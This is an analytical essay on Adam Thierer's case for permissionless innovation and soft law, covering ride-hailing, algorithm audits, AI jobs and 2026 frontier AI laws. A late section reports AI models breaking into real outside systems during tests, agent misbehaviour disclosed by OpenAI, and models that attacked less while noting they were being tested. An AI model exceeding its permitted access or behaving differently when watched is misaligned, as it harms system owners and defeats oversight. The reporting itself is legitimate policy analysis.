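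Thierer cited driverless cars as an example of soft law and the United Kingdom as a model. In 2016, British financial regulators pioneered the sandbox, which lets a company test a product under supervision before full release. He also argued that because courts had blocked social media laws in Florida and Texas under the First Amendment, most governance of social media would have to come from private ratings, parental controls and bodies such as Facebook's Oversight Board.

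He also restated when precaution is justified, quoting *Evasive Entrepreneurs*. The book's list joins the familiar five conditions with "or" and adds harms "directly threatening to life and limb". Far more technologies qualify under this wording, since driverless cars, drones and medical devices can all threaten life and limb. Thierer accepts in the same report that serious risks may need binding rules, so his disagreement with many regulators is over how many technologies qualify.

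### Evasive entrepreneurs

Officials turn to soft law when they cannot keep up with new technology. *Evasive Entrepreneurs*, which the Cato Institute published while Thierer was at Mercatus, is about how innovators act in that situation. An evasive entrepreneur does not always conform to legal or social norms. Thierer reserves the term "regulatory entrepreneurs" for those who set out to change the law as part of their business. He argues that society should tolerate, and often embrace, some evasive behaviour because it brings people useful products and pressures officials to drop outdated rules.

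Thierer uses "technological civil disobedience" to mean using technology to disobey laws that people find offensive, confusing, expensive "or perhaps just annoying and irrelevant". This is a much looser standard than that of Martin Luther King, who broke unjust laws openly and accepted the penalty. A company that breaks a law because compliance is expensive may have a good case for changing the law, but the company has a financial motive and often tries to avoid punishment.

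Innovation arbitrage means moving an activity to a jurisdiction with more favourable rules. Amazon, for example, tested delivery drones in Canada and Britain while American regulators were slow to approve its flights. The threat to leave gives companies leverage, and Thierer thinks it makes crackdowns likely to backfire. However, moving only helps a company escape rules that depend on where it operates. If a rule covers everything sold in a large market, the company must still follow it to sell there.

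The book's boldest claim is that innovation may become the most important check on government power. Thierer borrows the reasoning from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people facing a failing organisation can complain ("voice") or leave ("exit"). Complaints work better when those in charge know that people can leave. Thierer treats a new product as a mild form of exit because it lets people escape a bad policy without leaving the country or overthrowing its government.

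### Uber and the people outside the car

Thierer repeatedly uses ride-hailing as an example. Economists had argued for decades that taxi regulation protected incumbents at passengers' expense, but cities mostly ignored them. In *Voice, Exit, and Innovation*, the lead essay of an August 2020 exchange at Cato Unbound, Thierer says that Uber and Airbnb "changed the entire conversation in just a few short years".

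Uber started in San Francisco in 2010, and within months city and state regulators ordered it to stop. It dropped the word "Cab" from its name and kept operating. Uber and its rivals later let people carry passengers in their own cars without a taxi licence. California first fined the companies and then, in September 2013, created a new legal category for them that required background checks and insurance. By then many voters used the service and a ban would have been unpopular, so exit had strengthened voice, as Thierer's theory predicts.

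Passengers gained cheaper and more available rides, and investors gained a valuable company, but some of the risk fell on others. On New Year's Eve 2013 an Uber driver struck and killed six-year-old Sofia Liu in a San Francisco crosswalk and injured her mother and brother. The driver was logged in to the app but had no passenger, and Uber said its insurance did not apply. Personal car insurance often excludes commercial driving, so a victim could be left without coverage from either policy. Liu's family sued and later settled with Uber. In 2014 California passed a law that required coverage from the moment a driver logs in.

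Thierer relies on the common law to handle harms like this, and the lawsuit did eventually bring a settlement. But states generally require even ordinary drivers to carry insurance rather than relying on lawsuits alone. Unlike Uber's customers, pedestrians could not choose whether the convenience was worth the risk to themselves. The gap was also cheap to close, so closing it in advance would not have required banning ride-hailing.

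Taxi owners also lost money. New York taxi medallions, the permits needed to run a cab, sold for more than $1 million in 2014 and under $200,000 a few years later. Much of the drop came from the loss of a monopoly, which Thierer reasonably counts as a benefit to everyone else, and reckless lending had inflated the earlier price. Still, the city had auctioned some of those permits itself, and many buyers were drivers who had borrowed heavily.

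The best defence of Uber is that asking for permission first would probably have failed. Taxi companies had blocked reform for decades and would have used any hearing to block it again. This defence is stronger for breaking rules that keep out competitors than for ignoring rules that protect bystanders. Uber also went beyond open defiance by using software called Greyball to identify suspected enforcement officers and show them cars that did not exist. Thierer wants officials to learn from the experiment, and Greyball made that harder.

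The three respondents at Cato Unbound were broadly sympathetic, and none pressed the question of harm to third parties. The law professor Ilya Somin argued that digital exit cannot replace the freedom to move, since where people live still determines most of their opportunities. He also addressed Hirschman's worry that exit can weaken voice because the people most able to demand reform may leave first. Somin thinks this happens only in narrow circumstances, and cites studies finding that school vouchers improved the public schools that some pupils left. Mikayla Novak, a sociologist, used Black Lives Matter to show that technology can also amplify voice directly, as when protesters share videos of police violence.

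Max Borders criticized Thierer from the other side. Thierer had written that entrepreneurs need a "clear green light from policymakers", and Borders pointed out that this sounds like asking permission. He wanted innovators to make officials redundant. Thierer replied that calls for revolution scare away potential converts and that some agencies will be around for a long time, so he would take small gains where he could. He noted that ride-hailing companies still face many regulations but that the old taxi cartels are not coming back. On this account, evasion gets entrepreneurs better terms from the state, which still has to write rules for the harms that evasion reveals.

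### The forecast and the AI laws

At first, AI fitted the forecast that soft law would become the norm. Tech Monitor reports that researchers at Arizona State University found 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them in the last three years of that period. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* describes an analysis that found about two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. In 2022 Thierer predicted that AI bills in Congress would bring "lots of talk and little action".

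The leading AI companies then wrote their own safety frameworks, which set out how they would test powerful models for dangerous abilities and how they would respond to the results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. The frameworks were soft law of the kind Thierer had described, and within two years legislators had begun to make them binding.

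The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, describes the requirements in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes the Illinois audits. The three laws apply to large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems:

| Law | In effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections |
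| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

All three laws build on what companies were already doing. California lets each developer write its own framework but can fine a developer that fails to follow it. This addresses the weakness that Coglianese and the Carnegie Council identified, because breaking a once-voluntary promise now carries a penalty. Illinois goes further by having an outside auditor check whether the company has kept its commitments. None of the laws requires a licence to release a model, so they remain some distance from the precautionary principle as Thierer defines it.

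The EU's AI Act is more demanding, and its history gives Thierer more support. It imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, which is close to a textbook case of the pacing problem. Yet the same amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, effective December 2, 2026, so legislators can evidently move quickly when the harm is specific. The EU also uses soft law within the Act, through a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply.

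Thierer was right that Congress would not lead. The binding American rules on frontier developers came from the states, and federal policy has changed with each administration. Liu (2026) notes in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that the Trump administration rescinded earlier executive orders on AI oversight and then, in June 2026, issued its own order setting up the first federal review framework for frontier models. Officials can revise soft law quickly, as Thierer says, which also means a new administration can quickly discard it.

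His forecast was too strong for frontier AI, where soft law became the basis for hard law within a few years. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article that cites Thierer, argues that the instinct to legislate on new technology is usually stronger than the justification for it. There is little evidence so far on whether the new laws reduce risk or merely add paperwork, because New York and Illinois have yet to enforce theirs and California's is less than a year old.

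## Algorithms and AI policy, 2014 to 2022

In 2014 Thierer applied his framework to robotics and AI in a reply to Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who had proposed a federal agency for robots. He extended the argument in a 2016 comment to the White House and a long 2017 paper. He wrote all three before general-purpose chatbots existed, and several of his forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

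### The Federal Robotics Commission

Calo's Brookings paper, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, begins with reports that Toyota cars were accelerating on their own. NHTSA lacked the expertise to examine the software and had to borrow engineers from NASA, who cleared it in 2011. Calo blamed a similar lack of expertise for making some regulators too cautious and others too lenient. The FAA was refusing drone deliveries it did not understand, while some critics thought the FDA had approved surgical robots too quickly. He wanted a standing body of experts to advise agencies, courts and states. It would not write rules, "at least not in any initial incarnation".

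Thierer replied in *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), restating his default of permissionless innovation and arguing that government should avoid creating agencies for particular technologies. Calo's commission would not have restrained anyone at first, so it conflicted mainly with Thierer's dislike of specialised agencies. Reason's *Regulatory Robophobia* supported that dislike by arguing that officials nearly always expand their powers and that the robotics industry would try to capture its regulator. Those are real risks, but an industry would gain little by capturing an adviser that cannot license or forbid anything.

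Calo also raised a problem with liability. Robots can behave in useful ways that their operators did not anticipate, but criminal and tort law usually depend on intent or foreseeability. A court might therefore have a victim but no one it could hold responsible. Calo feared that operators would use dangerous machines too freely, or would avoid useful ones because they could not predict their liability. Thierer relies heavily on the courts for safety, so his framework needs them to solve this problem, and a body like the one Calo proposed could have helped.

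### The proposals Thierer opposed

Thierer and Castillo (2016) responded to a White House request for comments on AI with *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that regulating AI makes little sense until policymakers define it. They wanted to exempt low-risk uses from rules meant for riskier ones, but accepted that systems posing substantial risks to public welfare might need more regulatory attention. They also cited an estimate, from a study done for Facebook, that AI would add between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion to the economy over ten years.

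The next year Thierer and colleagues expanded the comment into a 56-page paper. They grouped several quite different proposals together as precautionary.

Matthew Scherer's Artificial Intelligence Development Act would have set up an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Thierer and colleagues describe such certification as "requiring innovators to subject their technologies to regulatory review". But under Scherer's plan, companies could still sell uncertified systems. They would have limited liability for certified systems and strict liability for uncertified ones, meaning a victim would not have to prove negligence. Scherer used liability, Thierer's preferred tool, to encourage companies to seek review.

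Andrew Tutt's "FDA for algorithms" was much closer to what Thierer opposes. Tutt doubted that courts could handle the harms of complex algorithms. He proposed a federal agency that would classify algorithms, set standards and keep the most dangerous ones off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. Simpler algorithms would have faced lighter rules or none.

The law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale were more concerned with secrecy. Citron wanted the Federal Trade Commission to be able to audit companies' proprietary software. In 2008, Pasquale called for a Federal Search Commission that could look inside a search engine and decide whether anyone had manipulated its results illegitimately. Auditing a product already in use does not require its maker to get permission first, but Thierer and colleagues feared that officials would also audit or halt unfinished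 work.

### Bias, audits and human deciders

Much of the case for audits came from studies of discrimination. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard found that Google searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting a criminal record. In 2016 ProPublica reported that software used to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants.

Thierer and colleagues reply that existing law may already cover many of these harms. This is right in principle, since an employer cannot escape discrimination law by letting a program choose whom to hire. But a rejected applicant rarely knows how the program worked, and someone has to find the evidence. Thierer and colleagues nonetheless criticise a 2014 White House report that asked agencies to identify discriminatory uses of data and plan how to resolve "violations of law", and an FTC report that promised action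 where data practices might break existing laws. They worry that vague enforcement will scare innovators away, but unenforced laws would give victims little protection.

They reply to Citron and Pasquale that an auditor would be "a new opaque authority". The public would have to trust distant officials as well as distant companies, and industry might capture the officials. They add that reading the code may reveal little, because much of a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from data. This is a good objection to inspecting code, but an auditor can also test a system from outside. Sweeney found the pattern in the advertisements by running searches, without seeing any code, and published her method so that others could check it.

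Thierer and colleagues also expect companies to correct their own mistakes because accurate results are profitable, and they note that Google helped fund Sweeney's research. This incentive works when an error annoys the paying customer, but less well when the customer is an advertiser or employer and the error harms someone else.

Their best reply comes from the law professor Anupam Chander, who says an algorithm must be judged against the people it replaces, since "the ultimate black box is the human mind". A hiring program with some bias may still be fairer than the managers it replaced. But showing this requires measuring the bias of both, which is a reason to have audits. One program may also screen applicants for many employers, in which case it can repeat the same mistake about a person in each application.

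Thierer and colleagues make an exception for government. They say more public oversight is "perhaps appropriate" for sentencing software and for predictive policing, which uses past crime data to decide where officers patrol. They base this on the programs' relationship to the state, since they expect transparency from all government contractors. In making the exception, they concede a good deal to Citron, whose original 2007 article was about automated government decisions such as ending welfare benefits. It is less clear why the exception should stop at government, since job applicants often cannot refuse an employer's screening software, just as defendants cannot refuse a risk score.

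For everything else, they recommend soft law, including professional codes of ethics, international standards for robots and the Partnership on AI, a body that large technology companies founded in 2016. They also favor Marchant and Wallach's "governance coordinating committees", which would monitor a technology and bring together the institutions already working on it. They admit that these informal arrangements could turn into a "soft tyranny" of agency threats, and that capture might be harder to reverse than in an ordinary agency. Thierer later found that soft law works worse for disputes over values, which is a further reason for doubt because algorithmic bias is partly a dispute over what counts as fair.

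### Thierer's position by 2022

Over the next five years Thierer wrote more about how to govern AI, but his default did not change. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he answered the charge that he attacks only the strongest version of the precautionary principle. He quoted Sunstein's view that every version has regulators act against potential harms even when the causes are unclear. Thierer concluded that almost all versions treat innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". This conclusion goes too far, since weaker versions such as the Rio Declaration do not require developers to prove that their innovations are safe.

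In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released, Thierer began a running list of his AI research on the Technology Liberation Front blog. He wrote there that many concerns about algorithms deserve "appropriate governance steps", and that he would dedicate his life to arguing for the wide availability of AI.

### The forecast of specialised AI

In 2017 Thierer and colleagues predicted that most AI of "the next few decades" would remain "weak and highly specialized". Their examples were trading software, which could not recommend a Chinese restaurant, and Siri, which could not trade gold. They called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can become proficient in many fields, "by no means inevitable".

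Nine years later, a single chatbot can recommend the restaurant and write the trading software. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, its president said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The forecast was wrong about general-purpose models, which are now the focus of the political argument, though most AI programs in use may still be specialised, such as spam filters and route planners.

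The mistake also affects the policy advice. Thierer and colleagues wanted officials to sort AI by application, so that rules for experimental medicine would not burden a harmless social media tool. A general-purpose model can be used for both. Officials can still regulate each use separately, for instance by setting rules for hospitals that rely on a model's diagnoses, but such rules don't address dangers that arise in training or testing, before anyone has chosen a use.

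Another argument from 2017 has weakened. Thierer and colleagues, quoting Scherer, said that regulating AI in advance would be difficult partly because developing it required little physical infrastructure. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, cites an estimate of $8.2 billion for a representative data centre for training AI. A regulator can find a building like that, although a finished model is still hard to control once copies are circulating.

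Thierer could fairly say that the failed forecast supports his view that nobody can predict technology. But it also counts against waiting, because a regulator who plans to act once a danger becomes clear may have less time than expected.

### Jobs

On automation, Thierer and colleagues argued mainly from history. Farming once employed most Americans and now employs under 3%, but workers found other jobs. They doubted a well-known 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. They also cited an analysis showing that companies making heavy use of industrial robots had added 1.25 million jobs in six years. That is weak evidence about total employment, since growing companies buy more robots and may take business from rivals that are cutting staff.

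They predicted that the change would cause temporary unemployment in some industries and warned that wages might stagnate. They argued that automation produces enough gain for the winners to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but their optimism was conditional on the losers actually being compensated. They discussed a universal basic income, a larger tax credit for low earners, and help for displaced workers modelled on an existing programme for people harmed by trade.

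*1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) described a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report also put white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. Unlike the observed fall, that estimate depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

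The cause of the decline is disputed. According to the report, AI is a possible cause, and the gap comes from people never being hired rather than from layoffs. The timing suggests that AI was not the only cause, because the decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers had reorganised around it and interest rates had been rising for a year. The Washington Examiner's *88,000 layoffs later, here’s why I’m still not panicking about AI* cites a tracker that attributed 88,000 American job cuts to AI in roughly the first half of 2026. Even if that count is right, those layoffs would explain only a small part of the decline.

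AI could also reduce employment without doing anybody's work. Krugman argues that data centres are drawing money away from other investment. A centre costing $8 billion employs perhaps 100 people once running, whereas the same money elsewhere would on average support more than 10,000 jobs. This might explain slower hiring in general, but not why white-collar work in particular has declined.

Thierer returned to the subject in July 2026, four months before the Burning Glass report. In the R Street Institute's *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn’t*, he lists newspaper headlines from 2015 and 2016 that predicted mass unemployment. His best example is the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would take over within five years. American radiologists are still in demand and earn over $500,000 on average.

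This is good evidence against the forecasts of 2016. It says less about current AI, because those forecasts concerned much narrower systems. Thierer also gives two theoretical reasons for optimism:

- **Jevons paradox.** When something becomes cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that total use rises. Cheaper legal advice, for example, could increase demand for legal work. Whether this creates jobs depends on whether people or AI systems do the extra work.
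- **Moravec's paradox.** Tasks that people find easy, such as moving around a cluttered room, are often hard for machines, while calculation is easy for them. This helps explain why truck drivers still have jobs, but it also suggests that office workers are more exposed, which fits the pattern in the Burning Glass report.

In 2017 Thierer and colleagues thought low-paid, repetitive work was most at risk. They listed software engineers and data scientists among the well-paid new jobs that earlier forecasters had failed to imagine. Their remedies suit displaced workers better than people who never get hired. A graduate who cannot find a first job cannot claim support for losing one, and cannot receive an earned income tax credit without earnings.

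Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs over the next decade vary widely. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu, usually sceptical about AI's effect on productivity, thinks AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within ten years. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, argues that governments should start preparing now, whether AI destroys jobs, changes them gradually or creates new ones. Such preparation is compatible with the compensation Thierer and colleagues called for in 2017 and does not require slowing the technology.

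### The harm test and the incidents of 2026

In a footnote to their 2017 paper, Thierer and colleagues also applied the five-part harm test to AI, writing that it may need more regulatory consideration when the threatened harm meets all five conditions. At the time they could describe the worst fears about AI as science fiction, but by late 2026 there were real failures to examine.

Anthropic (September 2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Fortune (October 2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.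 The results of the harm test depend on whether we apply it to incidents like these or to the catastrophe that some researchers fear, in which people lose control of a much more capable system:

| Condition | Incidents like those of 2026 | Loss of control over advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | Yes, several have already happened | Unknown, and experts disagree widely |
| Tangible | Real intrusions, but no physical damage | Yes |
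| Immediate | Yes | Timeline unclear |
| Irreversible | Mostly no, though nobody can recall leaked data | Probably |
| Catastrophic | No | Yes |

Neither column meets all five conditions, because the incidents were not catastrophic and nobody has shown that the catastrophe is probable or immediate. On a strict reading, Thierer's test permits no precaution against either. If one condition is enough, as some of his other wordings suggest, the test permits precautions against both.

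The argument that the strict test acts too late begins with the connection between the two columns. An AI system that breaks into computers against its developer's wishes does limited damage today, but a more capable one might do much more. The feared harm might become clearly probable and immediate only shortly before it happened, and preparing rules takes years, as the EU's delays show. Liability is also a weak deterrent, since no company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale. These failures also happened during testing, so rules that apply only after a product's release could not have prevented them.

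People inside the industry share some of this concern. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". That suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can bear the cost of such rules more easily than new rivals, but it does not explain why so many employees, who have more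 to lose from a slowdown than most people, would ask for one.

The case for ex post rules is that correction after the fact has worked so far. The reported harms were limited, the companies investigated and published them, and existing laws on computer intrusion and negligence still apply. There is also some evidence of learning. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a separate incident from its own testing and found that newer Claude models attacked less often. But those models also said more often that they were being tested, which may be why they attacked less.

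ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argues that restrictions on advanced AI would sacrifice medical and scientific progress, and that an American ban would give China an advantage without removing the risks. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, wants AI leaders to find their own solutions instead of passing the problem to politicians. Competition makes this difficult, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals.

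The incidents justify mandatory reporting and independent testing better than they justify a ban. Both are less burdensome than stopping development, and they would produce the evidence Thierer asks of those who want restrictions. The public learns of many of these failures only when a company discloses them.

### The superintelligence bill

Thierer has held much the same position since leaving Mercatus. In *Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he asked Congress to act promptly on a national AI framework, which fits his older view that innovators need a clear signal from government. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control.

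Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which closely matches Thierer's definition of the precautionary principle. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. Common Dreams describes the bill as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

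Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They object to its prison sentences of up to 20 years, its pause with no fixed end and its cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. They also say it contradicts Sanders's plan to fund public programmes from AI profits, since restricting the industry would shrink those profits. Sanders could reply that keeping control of the technology matters more to him than the lost money.

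Several of these objections go back to Thierer's earlier work. In 2014 he opposed a specialised agency, even a purely advisory one, and the new department would have far more power than Calo's commission. His 2016 complaint about definitions also applies. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". If OpenAI's president is right about Astra, the ban might cover a product already on sale.

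Defeating this bill would not settle the argument over narrower measures. Amodei's plan, which includes outside testing and the power to stop particular training runs, is closer to Tutt's, and most objections to a permanent ban do not apply to it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new Congress to want heavier regulation but notes that the president, who favours light regulation, could veto any bill.
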